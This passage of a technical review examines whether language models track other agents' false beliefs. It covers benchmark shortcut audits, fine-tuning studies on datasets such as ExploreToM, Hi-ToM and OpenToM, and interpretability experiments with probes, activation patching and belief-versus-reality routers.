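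With six questions, raising $p$ from 0.70 to 0.87 raises this from 12% to 43%. GPT-4o scored 11.1% on FANToM's strictest measure and the reasoning model o1-preview 44.4%, so a moderate improvement per question could explain a gap of that size. (The six questions are an invented example.)

To measure the effect, de Haan and colleagues propose comparing reasoning models with their base models over many attempts. A base model that is right with probability $p$ will be right at least once in $k$ attempts with probability

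$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

This works well for mathematical problems whose answers are almost impossible to guess, but badly for a story with two possible answers, because a model guessing at random has a 99.9% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. Researchers would also have to grade the model's written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

The experiment is small, with one story per variation. Even with thinking off, Claude differs from the base model Anthropic trained it from, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that training.

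The paper also includes figures from a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues that make it less clear that reasoning makes models more robust. Among them are scores on a version of ToMi paraphrased to remove accidental regularities in the original.

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% |
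| o1-preview | 100.0% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

With longer reasoning, o3-mini became almost perfect on false beliefs but much worse on true ones, and its average didn't change. This would be expected if the extra reasoning made it more likely to treat a character as mistaken. Its false-belief scores alone would suggest that it had nearly mastered the task. In contrast, o1 improved on true beliefs with more effort, from 37% to 49%. Every model in the comparison scored between 93% and 100% on a corrected version of BigToM, so that test no longer separates them.

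### Forty-one open models

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) ask how much a model can learn about beliefs from text alone. They tested 41 models from five families, all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained weights. The stories came from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, which had also collected answers from 613 people.

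The 192 passages consisted of 12 stories in 16 versions each. The versions varied whether the character saw the object move, which place the story mentioned first, which it mentioned last, and whether the final sentence said what the character "thinks" or where the character looks. A model that always named the first place mentioned, or always the object's starting place, would therefore score 50%.

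For each passage, the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two places:

$$\text{log odds} = \log P(\text{start}) - \log P(\text{end}).$$

Positive log odds mean the model assigns a higher probability to the starting place, which is correct only if the character missed the move. The researchers counted a model as sensitive to what the character knows if its log odds differed reliably depending on whether the character had seen the move.

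A model that is sensitive to what a character knows can still give many wrong answers. Suppose that when the character misses the move, a model gives the starting place a probability of 0.30 and the end place 0.10. When the character sees the move, it gives them 0.20 and 0.10. The log odds of the starting place over the end place fall from 1.10 to 0.69 (natural log). This change is in the right direction, but the model prefers the starting place both times, so it is wrong when the character sees the move.

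Fourteen of the 41 models (34%) were sensitive, all in the right direction. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best models reached 74.5%, compared with about 82.7% for people. The researchers ran seven larger models separately. All seven were sensitive, but their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%.

Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of parameters (the adjustable weights), but the best results came from models with 13 billion parameters, ahead of ones with 32 billion and 70 billion. The amount of training text and additional training to follow instructions had no reliable effect.

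Trott and colleagues also tested whether statistics learned from text could explain people's answers. If they could, knowing whether the character saw the move would not improve predictions of a person's answer beyond what the model's log odds predicted. Knowing this improved the predictions for every model. People were also more sensitive to the character's knowledge than any of the 41 models were.

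Both people and models chose the starting place more often after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". The effect in people was close to the middle of the range for the models. English speakers often use "thinks" when someone may be wrong, and a model could learn this from text. The word can therefore raise a model's score on false-belief stories and lower it on true-belief ones, even if the model doesn't track what the character saw.

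These results are compatible with those for reasoning models, because the 41 models completed a sentence without reasoning first and the sample included no closed models from the leading companies. Trott and colleagues chose open models partly because researchers can check their size and training, and a company can't change or withdraw them between experiments.

### Published tests and familiar templates

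Another problem is that closed models may have been trained on the test tasks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that GPT-4's training data probably included older theory-of-mind tasks. Hu and colleagues worry in particular about "training away", in which a company updates its model on the items it failed. The model's score would improve but its method would stay the same, as if someone had added 213 × 261 to a memorised table of products.

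New stories reduce this risk but do not remove it. De Haan and colleagues' phone-call story follows Ullman's almost sentence by sentence, with a flower in place of the cat. A model trained on Ullman's paper could have learned the pattern and filled in the new nouns. But Ullman's paper also includes the transparent containers and the cat on top of the box, and the reasoning models mostly failed the new versions of these two stories. Memorising Ullman's alterations would not by itself explain why the models passed some new versions and failed others.

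A newer model can also do very well on a false-belief test that a simple rule could pass. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models gave the probability that a character would look in each of several containers. GPT-5 put nearly 100% on the container that matched the character's false belief, in all three conditions and at every level of reasoning effort. It showed no "curse of knowledge", the tendency to let one's own knowledge influence one's estimate of what others believe. GPT-4o put only 43% on that container in one condition. However, the object's original container was the correct answer in every condition, so a model could have scored perfectly by always choosing it.

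GPT-5's advantage also appears in a different kind of task. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) studies whether models can plan actions that give someone else a particular belief. On its false-belief tasks, GPT-5 scored about 25 percentage points above people, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 21 points below them. These tasks don't alter a familiar story, so they can't show whether GPT-5 would still do well if one were altered.

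A model that reliably passed all six forms of the cat story, with new characters and plots, could not be relying on any one of the five simpler rules in the table. It might still follow a longer rule, such as "name the last place where the person saw the object or heard that it was", which also gets all six forms right. That rule would fail on a story in which John doesn't believe Mark, but a still longer rule could handle that story too. The answers alone also can't show whether the model keeps a record of John's belief or works out a reply only when someone asks.

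## What networks learn when they are trained on false-belief tasks

Researchers can train a language model on false-belief stories and then test it on a different kind of story. *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024) introduced ExploreToM, a program that searches for stories that are difficult for language models, and reported that training on these stories raised scores on well-known tests by up to 29 percentage points. The model may have become better at attributing beliefs, or it may have learned patterns that the training stories share with the tests.

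The studies in this dispute compare two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a story, a question and the right answer, and adjusts its weights to make that answer more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times, usually writing out its reasoning first, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A program checks only the format and final answer of each attempt, so a shortcut gets the same reward as sound reasoning if both lead to the same answer.

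### How the audit works

Zhong and colleagues trained models on FANToM and Hi-ToM. On Hi-ToM, the trained model did better on third- and fourth-order questions (above 95%) than on first- and second-order ones (89.5%), which made them suspect a shortcut. They then checked eight datasets for simple rules that beat both guessing and always giving the most common answer by at least 20 percentage points.

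They also looked for word-level cues, such as right answers that are longer than wrong ones or share more words with the story. For each feature $Z$, they computed its mutual information with the correct answer $Y$, as a share of the total uncertainty about $Y$:

$$\frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)}{H(Y)}.$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the answer, a measure of how uncertain it is, and $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the feature is known. The score runs from 0 (the feature gives no information about the answer) to 1 (it determines the answer). The researchers averaged the scores for all the features and flagged a dataset if the average was at least 0.15. Averaging can hide a strong cue. If the longer of two options is right 80% of the time, length alone scores about 0.28, but averaging it with two useless features gives 0.09, so the dataset isn't flagged.

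ExploreToM, Hi-ToM, ToMi and FANToM failed the audit. OpenToM, a set of conversations called ToMATO, and two datasets that combine video with text (MMToM and MuMA-ToM) passed.

On ExploreToM, 58% of the questions are about a room, and the only or most prominent room in the story is the correct answer 98% of the time. For the other 42%, the last container mentioned is correct 72% of the time. Together, these two rules answer 87% of the questions correctly.

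Two rules score 75% overall on ToMi. One names the last container if the question includes "really" or "now", and the other names the first container if the question is about the beginning. These are the reality and memory questions of the Sally-Anne test, and the rules are a good way to answer them. A high total on ToMi may therefore reveal little about beliefs, but the rules' score doesn't show that its belief questions have a shortcut.

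### A nested story that the rule gets right, and one it gets wrong

The worst case in the audit was Hi-ToM, which *HI-TOM* (2023) introduced to test beliefs about beliefs. Its questions have 15 options, so guessing would score about 6.7%. A rule here called the last-exit rule gets 95% of them right by answering with the object's location at the time the outermost agent in the question left. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) still uses Hi-ToM.

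Suppose Nathan, Emma and Jack are in a room with some beans in a green crate. Nathan leaves. Emma moves the beans to a red envelope and leaves, and then Jack moves them to a blue drawer. Where does Nathan think that Emma thinks that Jack thinks the beans are? Nathan knows that all three saw the beans in the crate and doesn't know they were moved, so the answer is the crate. The last-exit rule gives the same answer without using any information about Emma or Jack.

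Now suppose Emma leaves first, while the beans are in the crate. Nathan then moves them to the envelope while Jack watches, and leaves. Nathan knows that Emma missed the move, so he thinks that she thinks that Jack thinks the beans are in the crate. The last-exit rule gives the wrong answer, the envelope.

In stories like these, everyone starts in the room, nobody comes back or passes on news, and people who have left assume that nothing has changed. Let $t_1$ be the time when the outermost person leaves, $t_2$ the time when the next person named leaves, and so on up to $t_k$. If $L(t)$ is the object's place at time $t$, then

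$$\text{correct answer} = L(\min(t_1, \dots, t_k)), \qquad \text{last-exit rule} = L(t_1).$$

The two agree if the outermost person leaves first, or if nobody moves the object between the two exits. They always agree on first-order questions, which name only one person. If the order of the names were unrelated to the order of leaving, the outermost of four people would leave first only a quarter of the time. The rule is right on 99% of third- and fourth-order questions, so Hi-ToM must have very few items like the second story.

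Some of Hi-ToM's stories are more complicated because characters return after leaving a room. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes one in which Oliver leaves the playroom three times. The tangerine is in a blue pantry the first two times he leaves and in a red drawer the third. The correct answer to the fourth-order question about Oliver is the blue pantry, so the rule fails if it uses his last exit. Zhong and colleagues' wording doesn't specify which exit to use.

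### Training on ExploreToM

To see how training on a flagged dataset affects models, Zhong and colleagues trained versions of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 with about 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on ExploreToM. They then tested the models on ExploreToM and Hi-ToM.

| Training | 3B: ExploreToM | 3B: Hi-ToM | 7B: ExploreToM | 7B: Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 38.5% | 62.0% | 43.6% |
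| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.4% | 32.5% | 95.8% | 34.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, with reasoning | 93.2% | 31.3% | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, without reasoning | 95.8% | 32.0% | 96.1% | 34.0% |

Every trained model scored above 93% on ExploreToM but 6 to 10 points worse than the untrained model on Hi-ToM. Language models acting as judges rated the logical consistency of the reasoning at 4.5 out of 10 before reinforcement learning and 1.0 afterwards.

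Hi-ToM has a shortcut of its own, which makes a high score hard to interpret because a model could have used it. But a model that had learned to work out nested beliefs should do well on Hi-ToM with or without the shortcut, so the fall in accuracy is still good evidence that training on ExploreToM didn't produce a general ability.

A lower score on Hi-ToM is weaker evidence about what the models learned instead, because a model that names the last container would lose points, but so would one that struggles with the unfamiliar format. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, also trained the 7B model on ExploreToM. Its accuracy fell from 44.4% to 37.1% on Hi-ToM but hardly changed on OpenToM, going from 59.2% to 60.0%. So the harm seems to depend on the test, and a broad loss of ability is unlikely.

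### Training on datasets that passed the audit

Results on the datasets without known shortcuts were much better. The table gives the 7B model's accuracy after training on OpenToM or ToMATO. The last two columns show its accuracy when trained on OpenToM and tested on other data.

| Training | OpenToM | ToMATO | From OpenToM to ToMATO | From OpenToM to ExploreToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 62.0% |
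| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.1% | 87.9% | 56.8% | 63.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, without reasoning | 78.7% | 87.1% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Reinforcement learning, with reasoning | 89.1% | 90.0% | 70.4% | 71.0% |

Reinforcement learning with reasoning did best and was the only method to improve accuracy on both of the other datasets. But the gain on ToMATO was only 2.9 points, and the larger gain was on ExploreToM, where a model can score well by using shortcuts. Nested questions provide better evidence. After reinforcement learning on only OpenToM's first-order questions, the model answered 74.3% of the dataset's second-order questions correctly, compared with 65.3% after supervised fine-tuning and 45.7% with no training.

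Zhong and colleagues also had GPT-5 change a few words in each story so that the right answer changed. Suppose a model answers a share $a$ of the original questions correctly and a share $b$ of the altered ones. It must get both versions right in at least $a + b - 1$ of the pairs, so among the originals it gets right, the share for which it also gets the altered version right is at least

$$\frac{a + b - 1}{a}.$$

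On OpenToM, this minimum was 79% after reinforcement learning with reasoning and 59% after supervised fine-tuning, so the model trained by reinforcement learning clearly depended less on fixed associations. However, the researchers' example of an edit changes "like" to "dislike". That alters a character's preference but not what anyone saw, so it tests something other than false belief.

The gains should be interpreted with similar caution. Reinforcement learning with reasoning beat supervised fine-tuning by only 1.3 points on ToMATO's belief questions, but by 11 points on OpenToM's questions about attitudes. Its strongest result for belief was on OpenToM's second-order questions about an object's exact location, where accuracy was 85%, compared with 68% after supervised fine-tuning.

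### Removing cues from OpenToM

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets that passed may contain undetected shortcuts. Because of the 20-point margin, a dataset of balanced two-option questions would pass even if a rule answered 69% of them correctly. The audit can also miss cues that are hard to write into a short program but easy for a language model to learn.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried to remove cues when they built the *OpenToM* dataset. They looked for phrases that overlapped heavily with a question or gave away its answer, and revised 17.8% of the draft stories as a result.

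Questions about attitudes needed a different solution. In one story, Sam loves a rubber duck, but Amy thinks he hates it. Amy is considerate, so she moves the duck to her backpack to keep it away from him, and Sam sees her. Sam should react badly, because he knows only that Amy has taken something he loves. A model might instead predict a good reaction because the story calls Amy considerate or mentions her kind intention, neither of which Sam can observe. To weaken the association of these cues with good reactions, Xu and colleagues randomly gave some characters false beliefs about what the other character likes, so that kind people sometimes do unwelcome things.

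One cue, visibility, remains by design. To avoid ambiguity, each story mentions whether the other character noticed the move. A model that names the new place if he noticed and the old place if he didn't should therefore answer the first-order location questions correctly. The cue is hard to capture in a short program because the stories can express it in many different ways.

The cue is less useful for second-order questions. Amy doesn't know that Sam saw her, so she thinks he believes the duck is still in its bucket, although the story says he noticed the move. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model whose results fit this pattern. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed answers and false alarms and is at most 1, was 0.978 on questions about whether a character thinks the object is still in its first place and 0.749 on the second-order version. Second-order questions are also harder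 for someone who reasons from beliefs, so the difference doesn't show that the model used the cue.

### The same result with two interpretations

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning on Hi-ToM questions up to the third order, then tested them on fourth-order questions. Their best model scored 94.5%. Sarangi and Salam did the same, and their best model scored 94.2%. Lu and colleagues describe their result as successful generalisation, while Sarangi and Salam think their model was exploiting the dataset.

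Lu and colleagues trained models on 3,200 examples, 2,000 in the style of Hi-ToM and the rest from ExploreToM. Their best model, a 7B version built for long texts, had scored 17.8% on fourth-order questions before training. The researchers think the 7B models learned to track beliefs in their written reasoning. When they gave the best model's reasoning to GPT-4o-mini without its concluding sentence, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 30.5% to 77.3%. But the reasoning may have named the answer before the end, so this doesn't prove that the steps were sound.

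By contrast, the smaller 1.5B model's accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 40.7% to 79.2% while its responses became 88% shorter. Supervised fine-tuning, which didn't train models to reason, brought even a 0.5B model to 88.2% on fourth-order questions. Lu and colleagues conclude that models can solve these tests without reasoning explicitly about anyone's beliefs.

Sarangi and Salam base their interpretation partly on which questions were hardest. Questions about nested beliefs are harder for people, and they were also harder for the model before training. After training, they were easier for the model than the other questions.

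| Order of question | Untrained | Trained on orders 1 to 3 | Trained on order 4 only | Chance that the first person to leave is named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 65.8% | 73.3% | 35.0% | 20% |
| Second | 48.3% | 77.5% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Third | 29.2% | 86.7% | 73.3% | 60% |
| Fourth | 34.2% | 94.2% | 85.8% | 80% |

The paper suggests that Hi-ToM's templates may contain a regularity but doesn't identify it. The last-exit rule can't explain the results of the model trained only on fourth-order questions, because the rule should also work on first-order questions, where the model scored just 35%.

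A simpler rule fits better, which is to answer with the object's location at the moment the first person left the room. Hi-ToM's stories have five characters. If they leave in a random order, the first to leave is among the $k$ people named in a question with probability $k/5$, as the last column shows, and the rule then gives the right answer. It is also right when nobody moves the object between the first exit and the first exit by someone named in the question, so its scores should be somewhat higher than these percentages. The scores of the model trained only on fourth-order questions follow this pattern closely. The explanation is still a conjecture, because the calculation ignores stories in which people return or talk to each other.

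The reversed order of difficulty would not by itself show that the network used a shortcut. The correct answer depends on when the first of the named people left, and a network that had learned to find that exit might do no worse when a question names more people. But such a network should also have done well on first-order questions.

The two studies found different results on transfer partly because they tested it differently. Lu and colleagues' best model improved from 54.9% to 81.1% on ToMi, whose template stories closely resemble Hi-ToM's. Sarangi and Salam tested on OpenToM's longer narratives, where none of their seven combinations of training data significantly improved performance.

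Their results on FANToM are harder to reconcile with a general ability. After training on its two-choice questions, the model answered 91.5% of them correctly. But when asked to list which characters in the same conversations knew something or could answer a question, it scored 40.9%, slightly below its 43.0% before training. A model that kept track of what each character knew should have been able to use that information in both formats.

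Zhong and colleagues blame the datasets for these disagreements. That would explain why Lu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning did as well as reinforcement learning, and why Sarangi and Salam found so little transfer. But the choice of data may not account for the whole difference, because the training also differed. Sarangi and Salam used 900 examples from each dataset, while Zhong and colleagues used 2,800 from OpenToM and a learning rate 40 times as high.

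### A network trained only on first-order beliefs

All these models had been trained on huge amounts of text before they were trained on false-belief stories. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, avoided this by training a language model from scratch on artificial Sally-Anne stories. They trained the main version, which had about 370 million parameters, only on first-order questions, then tested it on second- and third-order ones.

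In each story, four to six characters enter a room that contains one object and three or four containers. Each character moves the object just before leaving and never returns. Wang and Wang controlled the number of characters $n$, the number of containers $q$, and the number of pairs $m$ in which one character watches the other leave. They used 12 combinations of these numbers, with at least a million training examples for each.

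The network answered nearly all first-order questions correctly. It scored about 56% to 79% on second-order questions and 38% to 69% on third-order ones, depending on the combination. Guessing would score 33% with three containers and 25% with four. Wang and Wang conclude that the network generalised spontaneously to higher-order beliefs.

However, the first-order questions don't require the network to track what anyone saw. Every character moves the object just before leaving, so the network can answer "Where does Oliver think the ball is?" by finding the sentence in which Oliver moves the ball. On a second-order question, it could do the same for one of the two characters named.

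Suppose the question is where Oliver thinks Jack thinks the ball is. If Oliver watched Jack leave, the answer is where Jack put it. Otherwise, by Wang and Wang's rules, it is where Oliver put it. The last-exit rule always gives Oliver's container, so it fails only when Oliver watched Jack leave and the two chose different containers. If every ordered pair of characters is equally likely to appear in a question, Oliver watched Jack leave with probability $p = m/(n(n-1))$, and the rule's expected accuracy is

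$$1 - p + \frac{p}{q}.$$

The table compares this with the network's scores for three containers. The last column gives the expected accuracy of always choosing Jack's container.

| Characters | Pairs in which one watches the other leave | Network, second-order | Last-exit rule | Always choosing Jack's container |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 79% | 78% | 56% |
| 5 | 7 | 70% | 77% | 57% |
| 5 | 8 | 62% | 73% | 60% |
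| 6 | 7 | 66% | 84% | 49% |
| 6 | 8 | 62% | 82% | 51% |
| 6 | 9 | 56% | 80% | 53% |

The last-exit rule gets some of the test questions wrong, but the average scores don't rule out that the network uses it. The rule would beat the network in ten of the 12 combinations and trail it by one or two points in the other two. Except with four characters, a network that sometimes looked up Oliver's move and sometimes Jack's could produce the scores in the table. Random guessing is therefore too low a baseline for this test.

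Larger versions of the network did better, and accuracy on second- and third-order questions rose above 80% in those with more than a billion parameters. If that holds for every combination, it beats the last-exit rule's expected second-order score in at least nine of the 12. Separate scores for the questions in which Oliver watched Jack leave would be much more informative, because the last-exit rule gets those right only when he and Jack chose the same container.

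## Looking for another agent's belief inside the network

Researchers can't tell from test scores alone how ToMnet, Wang and Wang's network or the larger language models reach their answers. But they can read and change every number inside a network, so they can look for an internal state that works as another agent's belief. Such a state would differ from reality when the agent is wrong, and it would determine what the network predicts.

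Aru and colleagues noted in 2022 that most research on theory of mind in neural networks had not examined the trained networks' weights or activity. They recommended finding a component that seems to carry information about another agent and then removing (ablating) it. If the network still solves the task, it was probably using a shortcut or didn't need that component.

Finding such a component doesn't settle what it stands for. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the pattern inside the network, from its content, which is what the pattern represents. An experiment may find the vehicle and leave at least three readings of its content:

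- Belief attribution: the pattern represents what a character takes to be true.
- General tracking: the pattern represents which things the text links together, such as a person, a container and a drink, whether or not anyone has a belief about them.
- Visibility rule: the pattern is the output of a learned rule, such as "give the new state if the character saw the change, and the old state otherwise".

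### What a probe can read

A linear probe multiplies each number in a piece of the network's activity, $x$, by a weight and adds up the results. It turns the total into a probability,

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers train the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on labelled examples, while the network itself stays fixed.

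In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained probes on Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open-weight language model. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. The researchers added a statement about what the pitcher contains and trained the probes to predict whether Noor believed the statement and whether it was true.

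| | "Almond milk" | "Oat milk" |
|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | True for Noor, true in fact | False for Noor, false in fact |
| Noor misses the swap | False for Noor, true in fact | True for Noor, false in fact |

The researchers trained a separate probe for each attention head, a component that moves information between words. Probes could read the facts from many heads. Probes for Noor's belief did no better than guessing on most heads, but they exceeded 80% accuracy on a group of heads in the middle layers.

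A probe that detected only whether Noor saw the swap would score 50%, because each row of the table contains one statement that is true for her and one that is false. So would a probe that detected only the facts. These heads must therefore combine what Noor saw with the facts, as the hidden unit did in Berthiaume and colleagues' small network. However, the visibility rule also gets all four cells right, so the probes can't distinguish it from belief attribution.

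Another early study, by Bortoletto and colleagues in 2024, found representations of reality in the earliest layers and of the character's belief in intermediate layers, according to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026). This order is consistent with the network working out the facts first and the character's view afterwards, but a probe shows only the layer at which information becomes readable.

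A probe can also be accurate partly because it has memorised the labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes giving each word an arbitrary label and training a second probe to predict these labels. The first probe's selectivity is its accuracy minus the second probe's. If the first scores 85% on the real labels and the second scores 80% on the arbitrary ones (invented figures), most of the first probe's accuracy could come from memorisation.

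Some controls target a particular cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies probes that predict whether a state in a model's reasoning leads to a correct answer. Such a probe could score well using only the state's position in the reasoning. The paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so that a control probe can use only the position. For belief, researchers could shuffle the labels among stories that describe the character's view of the change in the same words.

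*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares its probes with a classifier given only the words of the scenario. In three of the models it tests, the probes beat this classifier at most layers. The paper acknowledges that other cues in the wording may remain.

### When a readable belief doesn't steer the answer

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether Mistral uses the information the probes detect. They shifted an attention head's activity along the direction a probe had learned, then asked Mistral questions about new stories. The joint probe in the last row distinguishes all four cells of the table above.

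| Push applied to the activity | Belief questions, true-belief stories | Belief questions, false-belief stories | Action questions, false-belief stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 30% |
| Random direction | 97% | 33% | 29% |
| Towards "true for the character" | 96% | 30% | 30% |
| Away from "true in fact" | 84% | 49% | 29% |
| Towards "true for the character, false in fact" (joint probe) | 85% | 66% | 41% |

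The direction used to read the character's belief had almost no effect. The joint direction doubled accuracy on false-belief questions and the random direction did not, so the gain was not just the result of disturbing the network. The joint direction came from statements about belief but also helped with questions about what the character would do, which would be expected if both kinds of answer depend on a common state.

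A simpler explanation is that the push made the model favour the old state of affairs. That answer is right in false-belief stories and wrong in true-belief ones, which would explain why the false-belief score rose and the true-belief score fell. Mistral also got both versions of a story right more often, 58% of the time instead of 31%. But a constant push towards the old state could also cause this improvement if the model already favoured that state more when the character had missed the change.

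### Copying activity from one story to another

A more precise method copies activity between two stories that differ only in whether a character saw the change. With Noor's story, it would work as follows:

1. Run the model on the story in which Noor misses the swap, and ask what she thinks is in the pitcher. The answer should be oat milk.
2. Run it on the story in which she sees the swap, and record the activity. The answer should be almond milk.
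3. Run the first story again, but at one chosen layer and word, replace the activity with the recorded activity from the second story.
4. Let the model finish. If the copied activity carries what determines Noor's belief, the answer should change to almond milk.
5. Repeat this with many pairs of stories and count how often the answer changes as predicted.

Researchers can also copy only part of the activity. If $h_1$ is the activity in the first story, $h_2$ the activity in the second, and $P$ a projection that picks out the part of interest, then

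$$h_{\text{new}} = P h_2 + (I - P) h_1,$$

where $I$ leaves a vector unchanged. The formula takes one part from the second story and keeps the rest from the first.

Copying the network's activity from one story to another can change its answer but show very little about whether it represents beliefs. Activity near the end of the computation already contains the answer "almond milk", so copying it will change the output however the model arrived at that answer. Copying the activity for "sees" at the start only has the same effect as changing that word in the story. The best tests therefore predict an answer that the model wouldn't give for either story without the intervention.

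### Looking back through the story

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) devised a test of this kind in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. If Bob can't see what Carla does, he has no belief about what the cup holds, so the right answer is "unknown".

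They studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct in most detail and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. All three models answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, with or without sentences about who could see whom. Each intervention experiment used 80 pairs of stories for which the model answered correctly without intervention.

In the mechanism Prakash and colleagues propose, the model marks each character, object and drink by its order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each the second. The model stores the marks for Carla and the cup together with the mark for their drink. When a question mentions Carla and the cup, the model finds the matching marks and retrieves "second drink", which it then uses to retrieve the word "coffee". They call each retrieval a lookback.

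To test this, they made a second story with new drinks and the order reversed, so that Carla came first and her drink was tea. They ran both stories with the question about Carla's cup, then took the second run's activity at the last position before the answer and copied it into the first run. When they copied it after layer 56 of Llama-3-70B, the answer changed from coffee to tea in all 80 cases, so by then the activity contained the drink itself.

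When they copied the activity at layers between 34 and 52, the answer consistently became beer. Neither story gives that answer to this question, but the mechanism predicts it, because the copied activity at these layers means "first drink", and the first drink in the original story was beer. This is strong evidence that the model retrieves a position before it retrieves a word.

The information about who can see whom comes from sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." The researchers copied the model's activity from a story in which the character could see the other's actions into one in which the character couldn't, and checked whether its answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. Copying the activity at the visibility sentences worked between layers 10 and 23. Copying the activity at the question and answer worked after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither worked alone,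 but copying both did.

The researchers infer that another lookback takes place in those layers. The model marks the visibility sentence, then uses the mark at later words to retrieve information about the character Bob is watching. Exactly what it retrieves is uncertain, but when the researchers blocked attention to earlier sentences, the results suggested that it was Carla's order mark.

General tracking explains much of this well. Answering "What did Carla put in the cup?" would need the same two retrievals, and earlier studies found similar mechanisms in models that track which object has which property. Running the same interventions on questions like this one, which don't mention belief, would show whether any part of the mechanism is specific to belief.

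The prompt also includes the visibility rule: characters form beliefs only by acting or by observing an action, and the model should otherwise answer "unknown". The experiment therefore shows how a model applies a rule it has been given, but not whether it would have used that rule unprompted.

The model stores information separately for each character and updates Bob's when he can see Carla, which supports the case for belief attribution. The stored link between a character, an object and its contents also resembles a registration in Butterfill and Apperly's minimal theory of mind. But nobody in these stories changes what a container holds after filling it, so Bob can be ignorant of the contents but not wrong about them. The stories therefore don't test whether the model keeps an outdated belief.

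Prakash and colleagues therefore repeated some of the tests on Llama-3-70B with stories in which characters do hold false beliefs. These stories came from BigToM, the source of Noor's story. The researchers found similar steps at similar layers, although different parts of the activity carried the information. They call this evidence preliminary because they couldn't run all of the experiments on BigToM's stories.

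The mechanism may also be less general than it looks. With three characters, three objects and three drinks, all three models succeeded when nobody could see anyone else, but none succeeded consistently when the story included statements about who could see whom.

### One slot for belief and reality

In a July 2026 preprint, Steele and colleagues built on the lookback study to find where a model separates a character's belief from the facts. Their basic story is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes a sentence about what Anna thinks or about the cup's real colour. Both colours appear in the story, in random order, so the model can't consistently answer correctly by copying the only colour mentioned or repeating the latest one.

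They used a search method to find a small part of the activity that changes the answer in the desired way when copied between stories. They always tested this part on stories that the search hadn't used. The main results come from three open models without instruction training, which were given a few examples before each question to show the format.

| Result | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
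|---|---|---|---|
| Correct about Anna's belief, no intervention | 98% | 96% | 90% |
| Correct about reality, no intervention | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| Effect of the value slot on the other kind of question, relative to its own | 95% | 89% | 87% |
| Answers flipped by the matching router | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Largest effect of the wrong router, relative to the right one | 16% | 0% | 1% |

The value slot is the part of the model's activity that controls which colour it gives. Copying the slot found with questions about Anna's belief changed answers about reality almost as strongly as answers about her belief, and the slot found with questions about reality also changed answers about her belief almost as strongly. The slot therefore holds a colour without marking it as Anna's belief or as a fact.

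They found the separation at the end of the question instead, in part of the activity they call a router. To test it, they replaced this activity with the corresponding activity from another story, which stated someone's belief about a different object in a different colour. If the router carried a colour, the answer should change to that colour. If it only selected between belief and reality, a question about the real cup should get the answer "blue", which is Anna's belief in the original story. The answer was blue every time. A separate router switched answers from belief to reality.

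Ablation confirmed that the models use these routers. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B cut accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality router cut accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

The study also found information that a probe can read but the value slot doesn't use. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe on the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. With shuffled labels, the probe's accuracy fell to chance. Yet the slot at that word, which controls the answer, worked the same way for both sentences.

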